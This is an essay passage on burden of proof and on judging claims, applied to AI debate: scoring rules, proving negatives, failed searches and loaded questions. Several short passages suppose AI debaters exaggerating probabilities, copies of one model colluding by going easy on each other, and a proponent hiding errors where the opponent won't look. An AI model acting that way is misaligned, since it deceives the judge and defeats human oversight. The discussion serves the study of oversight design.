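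If a claim starts at a probability of 0.5, its odds are 1 to 1. To reach a threshold of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the proponent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the claim starts at 0.1, he needs a ratio of 81. A claim can therefore be hard to prove because it is implausible to begin with or because the threshold is high. Bodlović's cognitive presumptions lower the starting probability of claims that conflict with them, while his practical presumptions raise the threshold for such claims.

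Hahn and Oaksford doubt that the legal burden of proof belongs in ordinary argument. A court has to decide, but people in a discussion may only want to know how probable something is, and they don't need a threshold of proof for that. In *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, Walton and Macagno reply that everyday disputes can have the same structure as a trial, as when Wigmore's investor has to decide whether to invest his money.

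Each view seems right for a different use of debate. A judge needs a threshold to decide whether to run a program, but a judge who only has to estimate how likely it is to work should report the probability, because a verdict of "accepted" would not distinguish a probability of 0.91 from one of 0.999.

### Objections to putting numbers on proof

Gordon and Walton reject figures such as 0.51 for preponderance of the evidence and 0.81 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Their main reason is that probability theory requires statistics, and people often argue about facts because they have none. But their own model requires weights between 0 and 1, and it has no method for finding them either. Prakken and Sartor use such weights only as shorthand for judgements like "much stronger". A probability can at least be checked later. If a judge assigns 0.9 to each of a hundred claims, about ninety should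 turn out to be true.

English courts have disagreed about this too. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the use of probability in two family cases, one of which the Court of Appeal had criticised in 2018. They argue that the laws of probability help keep a court's findings consistent, though they don't claim that good fact-finding requires a Bayesian calculation.

Another objection is that a high probability is sometimes not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack and kill a guard. Any prisoner picked at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court could not convict him on that basis. Some theorists reply that the evidence is suspiciously thin, but that doesn't explain the problem if there is no more evidence to find. Christian Dahlman argues instead that convicting people on such statistics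 gives them no added incentive to obey the law, since the statistics are the same whatever any one person does.

Suppose 95 per cent of an AI system's past answers were correct. A judge with a 90 per cent threshold could accept its next answer without listening to the debate, and would usually be right. But the system would gain nothing by giving good evidence, and its opponent would gain nothing by finding a mistake. It seems sensible to use the track record as a starting point and still require evidence about the answer itself.

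A numerical threshold also causes problems when a claim has several parts. If two independent parts each have a probability of 0.7, each passes a threshold of 0.5, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which falls below it. Critics count this against the probabilistic view because courts seem to let a party win by proving each part separately.

A long argument can be doubtful even when each of its steps is probable. Ten independent steps with a probability of 0.9 each are all true only about 35 per cent of the time. For the whole argument to reach 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.99. Carneades doesn't make this calculation. It treats a premise as usable once the premise meets its own standard, so an argument can pass at every step and still have a doubtful conclusion, unless the audience gives the argument less weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy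 describes one reply to this problem, which is to assess the whole claim in the light of all the evidence. A judge can do this by applying the threshold to the conclusion, even after checking each step separately.

### When the judge has to assemble the proof

With a long argument, the judge may be unable to tell whether the proponent has given a proof. In many logics for uncertain reasoning, a conclusion follows from a set of statements if a proof exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Gordon and colleagues require more in Carneades, where a claim is acceptable only if the arguments already presented amount to a proof. Gordon and Walton likewise count only arguments that somebody has put forward in the dialogue. Under their condition, a proponent hasn't met his burden of proof if the audience must solve a hard problem to assemble the proof.

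Suppose a proponent submits forty statements and says that together they prove his claim. Six of them are enough to prove it, but he doesn't say which. There are 3,838,380 ways to choose six statements from forty, so the judge could search for a very long time. Gordon and Walton's condition lets the judge reject the submission without showing that the claim is false, or even that the proof is missing. If the proponent names the six statements and explains how they support the claim, the judge has only one combination to check.

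An honest proponent usually has little extra work to do, because he should already know which statements he is relying on. A proponent who has no proof can't avoid the difficulty by adding more statements. The same rule could apply to an opponent who submits forty objections and leaves the judge to work out which matter.

But the condition doesn't limit the length of an argument. A proponent could set out 4,000 steps in order, with a reason for each. The judge would have nothing to assemble, but checking the steps at thirty seconds each would take more than 33 hours. A judge with two hours could check only 240 of them. The condition also doesn't help when an argument has a flaw that neither debater can locate, because the argument can still look complete.

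A separate limit on argument length would deal with the 33 hours, but it would also exclude some true claims that have no short proof. If the rules allow longer arguments, the judge needs a reliable way to decide after checking only part of an argument.

Whether a problem is hard also depends on the judge. An engineer may see at once how a test result supports a claim about a pump, while a weaker judge needs three more steps. The rules could let the judge ask for a missing step before rejecting the argument. Otherwise a proponent might lose because he overestimated what the judge knew.

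### Scoring the debaters' own probabilities

Debaters can also state probabilities, and how the judge rewards them affects whether they do so honestly. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that is 98 per cent likely to be true. An honest debater gives that figure, and a dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. Declaring whoever was closer to the outcome the winner teaches debaters to exaggerate, because the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98 per cent of the time.

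Barnes and Christiano's solution is a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. One such rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what turned out to be true. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative.

| | Debater says 98% | Debater says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the claim is true | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
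| Score if the claim is false | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Expected score | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater gains about 0.02 each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over a hundred such claims, it can expect to gain about 2 points and lose about 10.6.

No other exaggeration would work better. If the true probability is p and the debater states q, its expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. The expected score is highest there, so understating the probability also lowers it.

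The developer has to reward debaters for the score itself, not just for having the higher one. If the debaters make thirty such claims and the higher total wins, there is about a 55 per cent chance that all thirty are true and the dishonest debater wins. This brings back the incentive to exaggerate, even though each claim was scored properly. To keep the debaters in competition, the developer can reward each by the difference between their scores, which still makes honesty the best policy on average.

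A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score against. For a weather forecast, the outcome is whether it rained. In an AI debate, the truth may be unknown, so the judge's verdict has to stand in for it. If the judge would accept a claim 99.9 per cent of the time when it is only 98 per cent likely to be true, the debater gets the best expected score by reporting 99.9 per cent. The rule then rewards the debater for predicting the judge's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

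The judge may also have to make very fine distinctions. When Barnes and Christiano broke down one pair of honest arguments about physics into smaller questions, the largest disagreement left was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

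## Judging claims that something does not exist or did not happen

Debaters who have to show that something doesn't exist often protest that nobody can prove a negative. If that were true, giving them the burden of proof would be pointless, however low the standard. Even prominent sceptics have accepted it. Richard Dawkins wrote that we can never absolutely prove the non-existence of anything, and Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, conceded the point on television.

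The philosopher Steven Hales, in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), rejects the saying that you can't prove a negative. In a later version of the essay for *Skeptic*, Hales starts with a negative that logicians can prove, the law of non-contradiction, which holds that no statement is both true and false. Anyone who proves a positive claim also proves a negative one, that the claim is not false. The saying is itself a negative, so anyone who proved it would also refute it.

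This refutes the saying as a rule of logic, but it doesn't help someone who has to show that there have never been any unicorns. For that, Hales argues that if unicorns had existed, there would be unicorn fossils, and there are none, so unicorns never existed. A critic could demand proof of both premises, but Hales replies that if every premise needed proof, nobody could prove anything, positive or negative. That is true, but a judge still has to decide whether these premises are good enough. The first premise is more convincing for unicorns than it would be for a species of jellyfish, which has no bones to fossilize.

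Believers in Bigfoot can always say that he is hiding in the next stand of trees, so a search can't make us certain that he doesn't exist. Hales answers that observation doesn't give certainty about positive claims either. "All swans are white" looked well supported until Europeans found black swans in Australia. A judge who requires certainty only from the person who denies that something exists applies a double standard.

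### What a single example can settle

Negative claims often take more work to prove, as with the leaked memo, but this is because of their logical form, not the word "no".

| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody in the office leaked the memo | One leaker | A complete search that finds no leaker |
| Nobody in the office leaked the memo | A complete search that finds no leaker | One leaker |
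| Everybody in the office kept the memo secret | A complete search that finds no leaker | One leaker |

The last two claims are the same, although one sounds negative and the other positive. Scientific laws can also be worded either way. The law of the conservation of energy, for example, implies that there is no perpetual motion machine.

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, no number of observations can verify a universal law, but one genuine exception refutes it. For Popper, then, refutation is the easier direction, while under Brandolini's law it is the harder one. Both can be right because Popper was writing about claims that something always holds, while people who complain about how hard refutation is are often dealing with claims that something happened somewhere. If questioning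 each of the two hundred people in the office takes fifteen minutes, one interview with the leaker could refute "nobody leaked it", but refuting "somebody leaked it" would mean questioning everyone, which would take fifty hours.

A claim that something does not exist or did not happen is easier to refute than to prove, but refuting it can still be difficult. Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation doesn't refute a claim conclusively, because the observer may be biased or the measurement wrong. An opponent who doesn't already know the one exception may also need almost as long to find it as a complete search would take.

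A judge can make an existence claim easier to refute by asking the proponent to be more specific. If the proponent says that one of the eight people in accounts leaked the memo, the opponent needs two hours to refute the claim instead of fifty. Specific claims can also be easier to prove. Chemists failed to find element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory.

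### Negatives that are easy to prove

Some searches are small enough to complete. To show that there is no prime number between 24 and 28, one only has to check that 25 is 5 × 5, 26 is 2 × 13 and 27 is 3 × 9.

Other proofs need no search. Euclid showed that there is no largest prime, although there are infinitely many numbers to check. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. With the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. No finite list therefore contains every prime, so there is no largest one.

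Outside mathematics, a single positive fact can rule something out. A woman accused of a burglary in London at nine doesn't have to account for her whole evening if a reliable recording shows her in Leeds at that time. A judge who is told that a negative can't be proved should first ask whether the debater could prove something incompatible with the accusation.

### When finding nothing is evidence

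A debater who claims that something does not exist or did not happen can often only report that nobody has found any evidence of it. In an argument from ignorance, someone infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the reverse. Textbooks usually call this a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second argument can be a good one if somebody has tested the drug properly. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that even the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

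Walton's test for a claim that something does not exist or did not happen is whether there would be evidence if the claim were false. *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* (2008) gives the example of historians who have studied Roman tombstones and accounts of military campaigns without finding a decoration awarded after a soldier's death. They can reasonably conclude that the Romans didn't award posthumous decorations, though they should change their minds if one turns up.

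The test is easiest to apply when a record is complete. If a railway timetable lists every stop and doesn't include Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. Hahn and colleagues show that completeness is a matter of degree. The organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't declined. That means Smith is coming if everyone has replied, but it isn't evidence either way if nobody has. The more people have replied, the safer it is to expect him.

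People seem to give more weight to the reliability of an argument's source than to whether the argument is positive or negative. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff rated arguments from 0 to 10. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a much smaller gap than the one between arguments from reliable sources (5.58) and unreliable ones (3.21). Source reliability is a better guide for a judge than a general suspicion of negative arguments.

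### How much a failed search shows

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually wrong when somebody has looked for the evidence. If bears usually leave tracks in the snow around a cabin, finding no tracks makes a recent visit less likely. But the lack of reported tracks is not evidence either way if nobody looked, or if a friend staying at the cabin always covers them up.

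Stephens's argument doesn't determine how much less likely a visit becomes. That depends on the search. Let p be the probability that X exists before the search, and d the probability that the search would find X if it existed. If the search never reports an X that isn't there, the probability that X exists after a failed search is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If X is as likely to exist as not, p is 0.5. When a search that would find an existing X 90 per cent of the time finds nothing, the probability that X exists falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. If the search would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47 per cent.

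| Chance that the search would find X | X exists, starting from 50% | X exists, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

Even a good search that finds nothing can leave a lot of doubt about whether X is absent if X was very likely to begin with. Two debaters may therefore agree on how good a search was and still disagree about whether X exists.

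The weight of a failed search also depends on how often the search would report something that isn't there. If a search would find a real X 90 per cent of the time but would also report one 80 per cent of the time when there was none, a report of nothing lowers the probability of X from 50 per cent only to 33 per cent. Hahn and colleagues use the detection and false alarm rates to explain why positive evidence is often stronger than negative evidence. Suppose a test detects 60 per cent of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Starting from even odds, a flagged drug is 92 per cent likely to be toxic, while an unflagged drug is only 70 per cent likely to be safe. If the detection rate were 95 per cent and the false alarm rate 40 per cent, the negative result would be the stronger evidence.

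### The search for Flight 447

In practice, the hardest number to estimate is the chance that the search would have found the thing if it were there. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that should have sent a sound signal underwater. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard neither.

French investigators later asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was likely to be, given the searches that had failed to find it. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues put the chance that the ships would have heard a beacon within range at 92 per cent if the two beacons survived or failed independently, and at 72 per cent if they were certain to survive or fail together. They thought the second case more likely and settled on 77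 per cent. Someone who had given the wreck an even chance of being within range should therefore have lowered that to about 19 per cent when the ships heard nothing.

But the wreck was within range. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal. The analysts had already doubted the beacons and had drawn a second map on the assumption that neither had worked. The wreck was in one of the more likely areas on that map, and a new search in 2011 found it within a week.

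Stone and colleagues were more cautious about the search in the first days after the crash, when aircraft took almost six days to find any floating debris. They allowed a 70 per cent chance that this search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. If a search would find X 90 per cent of the time when it works, but has a 70 per cent chance of not working at all, its overall chance of finding X is only 27 per cent. If X was as likely as not to exist beforehand, a search that finds nothing then leaves a 42 per cent chance that it exists, compared with 9 per cent if the search was known to have worked.

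Repeating a search doesn't help much if the same problem affects it each time. If X is as likely to exist as not, and a search would find it half the time if it did exist, one failed search lowers the chance that X exists to 33 per cent. A second, independent search that also fails lowers it to 20 per cent. But if the second search always misses whatever the first one missed, the chance stays at 33 per cent.

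### Russell's teapot

Some claims cannot be checked by searching. In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell thought it nonsense to conclude that nobody should doubt it. He was arguing against the idea that sceptics have to disprove religious doctrines.

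Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain why looking for the teapot is no use. Astronomers would see nothing whether or not it was there, so seeing nothing shouldn't change anyone's mind. If the chance that it exists was one in a billion before they looked, it is still one in a billion afterwards. We should reject the teapot because it was already so improbable before anyone looked.

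The philosopher Alvin Plantinga objected that there is plenty of evidence against the teapot. It could only have got there if a country with a space programme had launched it, and the launch would have been in the news. Russell had ruled out detection by telescope, but not indirect evidence of this kind. The philosopher Brian Garvey objected to the comparison with religion. People who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the universe, while an atheist and a theist disagree about why the universe is the way it is. On his view, the atheist also has a position to defend, so the dispute is mixed.

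Both objections seem right, but neither justifies the argument "you can't disprove it, so it's true". The teapot example shows that being impossible to disprove doesn't count in a claim's favour, but not that people who deny things never have to prove anything.

A debater can use Russell's trick to protect a claim when the evidence starts to go against it. Suppose he says a program contains a hidden fault, and his opponent looks for it and finds nothing. He then replies that the fault is too subtle for her to find. That may be true, and it makes her failed search less informative. But he hasn't given the judge any reason to think there is a fault, and a very subtle fault is usually less likely than a fault of any kind.

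### When the proof is out of reach

Lawyers call a requirement to prove something that a party cannot possibly prove a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. Suppose a company has patented a way of making a dye, and a rival starts selling the same dye. The company has to show that the rival used the patented method, but it can't see inside the rival's factory. The law can reverse the burden of proof, so that the rival has to show that it used a different method, or give the company a right to obtain the rival's records.

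The company's claim is positive, but it is nearly impossible to prove because the company lacks access to the evidence. The rival controls that evidence, so reversing the burden makes sense here, as it does for taxpayers. Reversing it would not help if the rival had bought the dye from a supplier that kept the method secret, because the rival would then face an impossible proof instead.

The same choice arises when the developer of an AI system says that none of the questions in a test appeared in the system's training data. Only the developer has the data, so it should carry the burden of proof. But a developer that wants a good score has a reason not to search very hard. It would be better to let the opponent search the data, if privacy and security allow it. If she finds nothing, that is some evidence for the developer's claim.

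Sometimes neither side has access to evidence that would settle the claim. Walton discusses a television interview in which Glenn Beck asked Keith Ellison, the first Muslim elected to the US Congress, to prove that he was not working with America's enemies. A loyal congressman and a careful spy would both have little evidence to show, so a lack of proof either way is weak evidence. Walton thinks the logical reply to such an accusation is to ask for evidence, although this can look weak to an audience. Ellison replied that he didn't need to prove his patriotism.

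Tuzet (2015) argues that in a trial, a lack of evidence can support a conclusion about what is plausible or about what the court should take as true. Walton illustrates the difference with missing persons. If someone disappears in mountains where nobody has ever survived a week, a month without news is good evidence that he is dead. A court can also presume someone dead after he disappears from a city, even though he could easily still be alive.

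*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are good even when the truth might well have gone undiscovered. Acquitting someone because nobody has proved her guilt is probably one of them. A judge can record a claim as "not shown" after a poor search, but needs a much better search to say "it isn't there".

### What an opponent's silence shows

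The claim that an argument contains no flaw is also a negative claim. In an AI debate, the main evidence for it is often that the opponent looked for a flaw and did not report one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the opponent was to find and report a flaw if there was one. An opponent that notices 80 per cent of flaws and reports 90 per cent of those it notices will report 72 per cent of all flaws, so its silence lowers the probability of a flaw from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent. If it reported only half of the flaws it noticed, its silence would lower the probability only to about 38 per cent.

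Young and colleagues tested how people interpret silence. Their 325 participants read about a politician who ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. People took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed, because a government politician would have liked to say that they had worked. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, than when he was a junior member with no role in finance. Their conclusion was also stronger when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal.

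An opponent in a debate wants to report flaws, so her silence suggests that she doesn't know of any. But she may not know enough to find them. If the debaters are copies of one AI model, they may also share the same mistakes, or could have learned to go easy on each other.

A minor objection can be informative too. Hahn and her co-authors studied how faint praise can damage someone's reputation. If a reference says only that James is punctual and polite, readers suspect that the writer had nothing better to say. Similarly, if a capable opponent with plenty of time complains only about a spelling mistake, she probably found nothing worse.

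Using one detection rate for all kinds of flaws is risky. Suppose an argument has a 25 per cent chance of containing an obvious flaw, which the opponent would report 90 per cent of the time, and a 25 per cent chance of containing a subtle one, which she would never notice. It cannot contain both. Her silence reduces the total chance of a flaw from 50 to about 35 per cent, and nearly all of what remains comes from subtle flaws. A second search like the first would reduce it only to about 34 per cent.

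Training could make this worse, because a proponent rewarded for winning may learn to put its errors where the opponent doesn't look. Researchers can measure how often the opponent finds ordinary mistakes by planting some, but a judge who relied on that rate would then put too much weight on the opponent's silence.

### Questions to ask about a failed search

Before accepting "we looked and found nothing", a judge can ask:

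1. How likely was it that the thing existed before anyone looked?
2. Where could it have been, and how much of that did the search cover?
3. How often has this method found similar things that were known to be there?
4. Could the search have failed completely without anyone noticing?
5. Could somebody have hidden the thing from this particular search?
6. Would the searcher have reported it?
7. If there was more than one search, could they all have missed it for the same reason?

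The answers can show that an impressive search provides only modest evidence. Suppose a program of 10,000 lines has a 10 per cent chance of containing a back door (a hidden way in for an attacker), which is equally likely to be anywhere in the code. An AI system has checked 6,000 lines with a method that catches 80 per cent of back doors. There is a 10 per cent chance that its tools weren't working, and it would report 95 per cent of what it found. If there is a back door, the chance that the system would have found and reported it is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 41 per cent. If the system reports nothing, the risk of a back door falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

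Checking the other 4,000 lines in the same way would only reduce the risk to about 3.4 per cent. If the judge will accept no more than 2 per cent, the proponent needs a better method or a way to show that the tools were working.

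## Judging bundled questions and bare challenges

A debater can slip a claim past a judge by asking a question that takes it for granted. The fallacy of many questions combines several claims or questions in one, so that a direct answer unfairly traps the other person into admitting something. In the ancient example "Have you lost your horns?", answering yes means admitting you had horns, and answering no means admitting you still have them. *The Fallacy of Many Questions* (Walton, 1999) also retells a story about the Greek philosopher Alexinus, who asked another philosopher whether he had stopped beating his father. The man answered that he hadn't been beating him and hadn't stopped, but Alexinus insisted on a plain yes or no.

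Aristotle explains in *Sophistical Refutations* that the trick of bundling questions works when nobody notices there is more than one, so a single answer seems enough. If part of a thing is good and part of it is bad, anyone who gives a one-word answer to "Is the whole good or bad?" will seem to say something false. Aristotle's remedy is to separate the questions at the start. He allows that a single answer does no harm when it is true of every part.

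The modern textbook examples are a little different. Moldovan (2022), in *Questions, Presuppositions and Fallacies*, points out that "When did you stop cheating on your income tax returns?" is only one question. The trouble comes from its presupposition, a claim that a person accepts by giving any direct answer. Here, that claim is that the person cheated.

Charles Hamblin, who founded the modern study of formal dialogue, doubted that this was a fallacy, because he took a fallacy to be an invalid argument, and someone who asks a misleading question has hardly argued for anything. The logician Jaakko Hintikka agreed that it isn't a mistake in inference, but as Moldovan reports, he concluded that theorists should stop defining fallacies as bad inferences. Hintikka's view suits a judge better. A judge who looked only for invalid arguments would not object to the tax question, even though it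 can get an accusation accepted without evidence.

Walton traces the unfairness of the tax question to a combination of three features. The question is complex, because "stop" implies both that the person used to cheat and that he no longer does. It is also loaded, meaning it presupposes something he hasn't accepted. And a direct answer has to be a date, so he can't directly say that he never cheated.

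A complex question is harmful only if it restricts the answers. "Will you pick up Fred and deliver him to the university at three o'clock?" is complex but harmless. In one case Walton describes, a police investigator asked a young man with a mental disability whether he had hidden a murder weapon in the field or the chimney. The young man wanted to please the investigator, so he said the chimney. The police found nothing there, and it later became clear that the young man had not been near the scene at the time of the murder.

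### Splitting a loaded question

Suppose a critic asks the company that makes a hospital pump, "When did you stop hiding the pump's wrong doses from hospitals?" The question contains four claims, and the company might want to reject any of them.

| Claim in the question | The company's reply if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| The pump has given wrong doses | "It has never given one" |
| The company knew about them | "We didn't know" |
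| The company hid them from hospitals | "We told the hospitals" |
| The company has stopped hiding them | "We are still hiding them" |

If all four claims are true, the company can give a date. So there are five possible replies, but the question allows only one. Even if each claim is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

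The critic can ask this question in four seconds. If the company needs 40 seconds to answer each of the four claims in it, a full reply takes two minutes and 40 seconds, forty times as long. A judge can reduce the imbalance by making the critic ask one thing at a time, beginning with "Has the pump ever given a wrong dose?" If the company says no, the critic has to show that the pump has done so before she can ask whether the company hid anything.

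Hamblin and the logician Erik Krabbe suggested asking the preliminary question first. Pilgram and Polcar object in *Questioning the fallacy of many questions* (2007) that this process has no natural end. Even "Has the pump ever given a wrong dose?" presupposes that there is a pump and that somebody can tell a wrong dose from a right one. If the critic had to check every assumption, the debate would take so long that everyone would lose sight of the point.

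Letting the company say which assumption it rejects seems more practical. Moldovan calls this kind of reply a corrective answer, as opposed to a direct answer, which accepts the assumptions. "We never hid them" takes about three seconds to say, and the critic must then support her claim or drop it. A judge should accept the reply as a proper answer, even if the critic demanded a date or a yes or no.

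This rule helps a weak judge, who doesn't have to know which assumptions are doubtful. But it works only if the debater notices the doubtful ones. Moldovan recalls a story, probably untrue, that Charles II asked the Royal Society why a dead fish makes a full bowl overflow when a live one doesn't, and its members tried to explain this difference, which doesn't exist.

### Questions that persuade the judge

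A loaded question can also work when the speaker expects no answer. Moldovan gives the example of a homeowner who asks how anyone can expect voters who rent to care if a property tax becomes "even more unfair". A listener who starts thinking about the voters may accept that the tax is already unfair. Moldovan treats this as a separate fallacy because it aims to persuade an audience rather than extract an admission.

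A debater in an AI debate can gain from a loaded question even if its opponent refuses to answer, because the judge has still seen the question. The refusal may even make it more memorable. A judge can guard against this by listing what the question presupposes and treating each item as a claim that nobody has supported yet. In the pump example, the list would contain four claims against the company, all without evidence.

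### When a complex question is fair

The tax question is reasonable if the person has already admitted to a court that he cheated. It can also be fair to presuppose something the listener doesn't yet know. Moldovan notes that people readily accept "John stopped smoking" from someone who knows John better than they do, and conversation would be very slow if they didn't. The presupposition doesn't have to be true for the question to be fair, either. Two people who both wrongly believe that France has a king can fairly ask each other how old he is.

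Pilgram and Polcar identify two cases in which a bundled question is clearly unfair. In the first, the person answering has already rejected the question's assumption. In the second, the assumption amounts to the claim the questioner is trying to establish, so anyone who disputes that claim has not accepted it. For example, if the debate is about whether the company hid the wrong doses, the critic can't fairly ask when it stopped hiding them.

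Pilgram and Polcar apply this to a 2001 BBC interview. Jeremy Paxman reminded Prime Minister Tony Blair of a promise to rebuild the National Health Service in five years, and asked whether he had underestimated the task. Blair said he didn't think so. When Paxman asked why he had said it could be done in five years, Blair replied, "We didn't." Later in the interview he accepted that the promise was in his party's manifesto. Pilgram and Polcar conclude that Paxman's question was fair and that Blair was at fault for being unclear about what he had promised.

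Paxman's question rested on a controversial assumption that Blair rejected, so a judge who heard only those few sentences might have sided with Blair. A judge of an AI debate has a transcript and can check whether a debater earlier accepted an assumption it now rejects.

### The endless "why?"

A bare "why?" presupposes very little, so a rule against loaded questions doesn't restrict it. Yet an opponent can use it to exhaust a proponent. Suppose the proponent answers each "why?" with two reasons, and the opponent then asks "why?" about both. After five rounds the opponent has asked 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions. At three seconds each, asking them takes about a minute and a half. If each answer takes four minutes, the proponent needs just over two hours.

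In *Topics*, Aristotle called anyone who keeps asking one thing for a long time a bad inquirer. If the other person keeps answering, Aristotle said, the questioner is babbling or failing to reason, and if the other person doesn't answer, the questioner should rebuke him or end the discussion. Aristotle was writing about people who build an argument from the answers they receive, but his complaint also applies to someone who endlessly asks "why?"

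Aristotle also limited how long someone may hold out against a general claim. The other side may fairly demand an objection only after supporting the claim with many instances. He thought it ill-tempered to keep refusing the claim after that without a counterexample or some argument against it. A judge could adopt the same order by requiring the proponent to give some support when the opponent asks "why?", and then requiring the opponent to say what is wrong with that support.

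A bare "why?" also has a disadvantage for the opponent. Macagno (2013), commenting on a paper by van Laar, points out that such a vague request lets the proponent reply in almost any way. If the opponent instead asks whether any expert supports the claim, the proponent has fewer options, but the opponent may have to defend the demand for an expert. An opponent who knows where an argument is weak therefore has good reason to be specific.

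### What a critic owes

The burden of criticism is the obligation an opponent takes on by criticising something, whereas what Walton has called the burden of questioning is the duty to raise criticisms. An AI debate needs both, because a weak judge depends on the opponent to raise doubts and may also need to know the reasons for them.

van Laar and Krabbe work out the burden of criticism with the dialogue about the test-tube. Bruce has said that it contains no phosphorus, and Wilma has made a pure challenge by asking whether he is sure. Before he answers, Bruce can make one of three countermoves. He can ask for an explanation ("What makes you doubt it?"), for a counterargument ("Why would there be any phosphorus?") or for a validation of her challenge ("Why is it appropriate to question that?").

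If Bruce requests an explanation, he invites Wilma to turn her pure challenge into a bound one, perhaps by mentioning another test for phosphorus that he hasn't tried. If he requests a counterargument, he wants her to show that the tube contains phosphorus. If he requests a validation, he wants her to show that she may question his claim in this discussion, whether or not it is true.

What Bruce may ask depends on whether Wilma has questioned a presumption, which is something they were both taking for granted. They may have agreed on it at the start or accepted it by entering a certain kind of discussion. For example, we can presume that a vicar giving a sermon accepts that God exists, and that biologists accept that all life needs phosphorus.

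| Bruce's request | If Wilma challenged an ordinary claim | If Wilma challenged a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of her doubt | He may ask, but she need not answer | He may ask, and she must answer |
| A counterargument | He may ask only if she said the claim was false, and then she must answer | He may ask only if she said the claim was false, and then she must answer |
| A validation of her challenge | He may not ask | He may ask, and she must answer |

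"Ordinary claim" here includes anything Wilma let pass earlier without criticising it. She may still question it, so her silence has not turned it into a presumption. But she may not challenge a point that she and Bruce agreed at the start was beyond question, like the axioms in a mathematical discussion.

Van Laar and Krabbe think that Wilma should explain an ordinary doubt if she can, even though the rules don't oblige her to. This can save a lot of work. Suppose there are six reasons why someone might doubt Bruce's phosphorus test, and he needs four minutes to answer each. If Wilma has one of them in mind but doesn't say which, he will need 14 minutes on average to answer it. If she spends ten seconds telling him, he needs only four minutes.

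Another of their rules stops Wilma from accepting an argument and then asking "why?" about its conclusion. Suppose she has accepted that the tube contains no phosphorus and that this is a good reason to think it contains no life. If she now wants to question that conclusion, she must also say that she no longer accepts the claim about phosphorus or no longer thinks it a good reason.

### Shifting, evading and thwarting

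Both sides can break these rules. Bruce shifts the burden of proof if he tells Wilma to prove there is phosphorus when she has only doubted his claim. Wilma evades the burden if she claims there is phosphorus and then refuses to argue for it, or if she questions a presumption and won't defend her right to do so.

Van Laar and Krabbe add a fallacy of thwarting, which Wilma commits if she questions a presumption and refuses to explain why. She has taken away something Bruce was relying on, perhaps his whole reason for entering the discussion. Because she hasn't told him what she now believes, he can't tell whether the discussion is worth continuing.

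Similarly, the philosopher Michael Rescorla thinks that someone who challenges a statement like "I have a physical body" owes an explanation but not a proof. Van Laar and Krabbe agree that the challenger doesn't have to prove the opposite, but they also require her to validate the challenge if asked. For example, if Wilma doubts that all life needs phosphorus, she might argue that recent findings give biologists reason to reconsider the claim.

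Rescorla's rule seems easier for a weak judge to apply, because a request for validation starts a second debate about what the debaters are allowed to question. But his rule would also let an opponent dismiss a well-established fact by mentioning any possibility. A judge could start with Rescorla's rule and ask for validation only when an opponent repeatedly challenges presumptions.

Either way, the opponent has less to do than if she had to prove the claim false. In *Motivated Doubts*, Van Laar (2014) criticises Walton for treating critics as though they could only ask a bare question or defend the opposite view, which leaves out bound challenges. Van Laar thinks recognising this third option would encourage people to be critical, because explaining a doubt is much easier than convincing a proponent that he is wrong.

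### When the critic only wants to win

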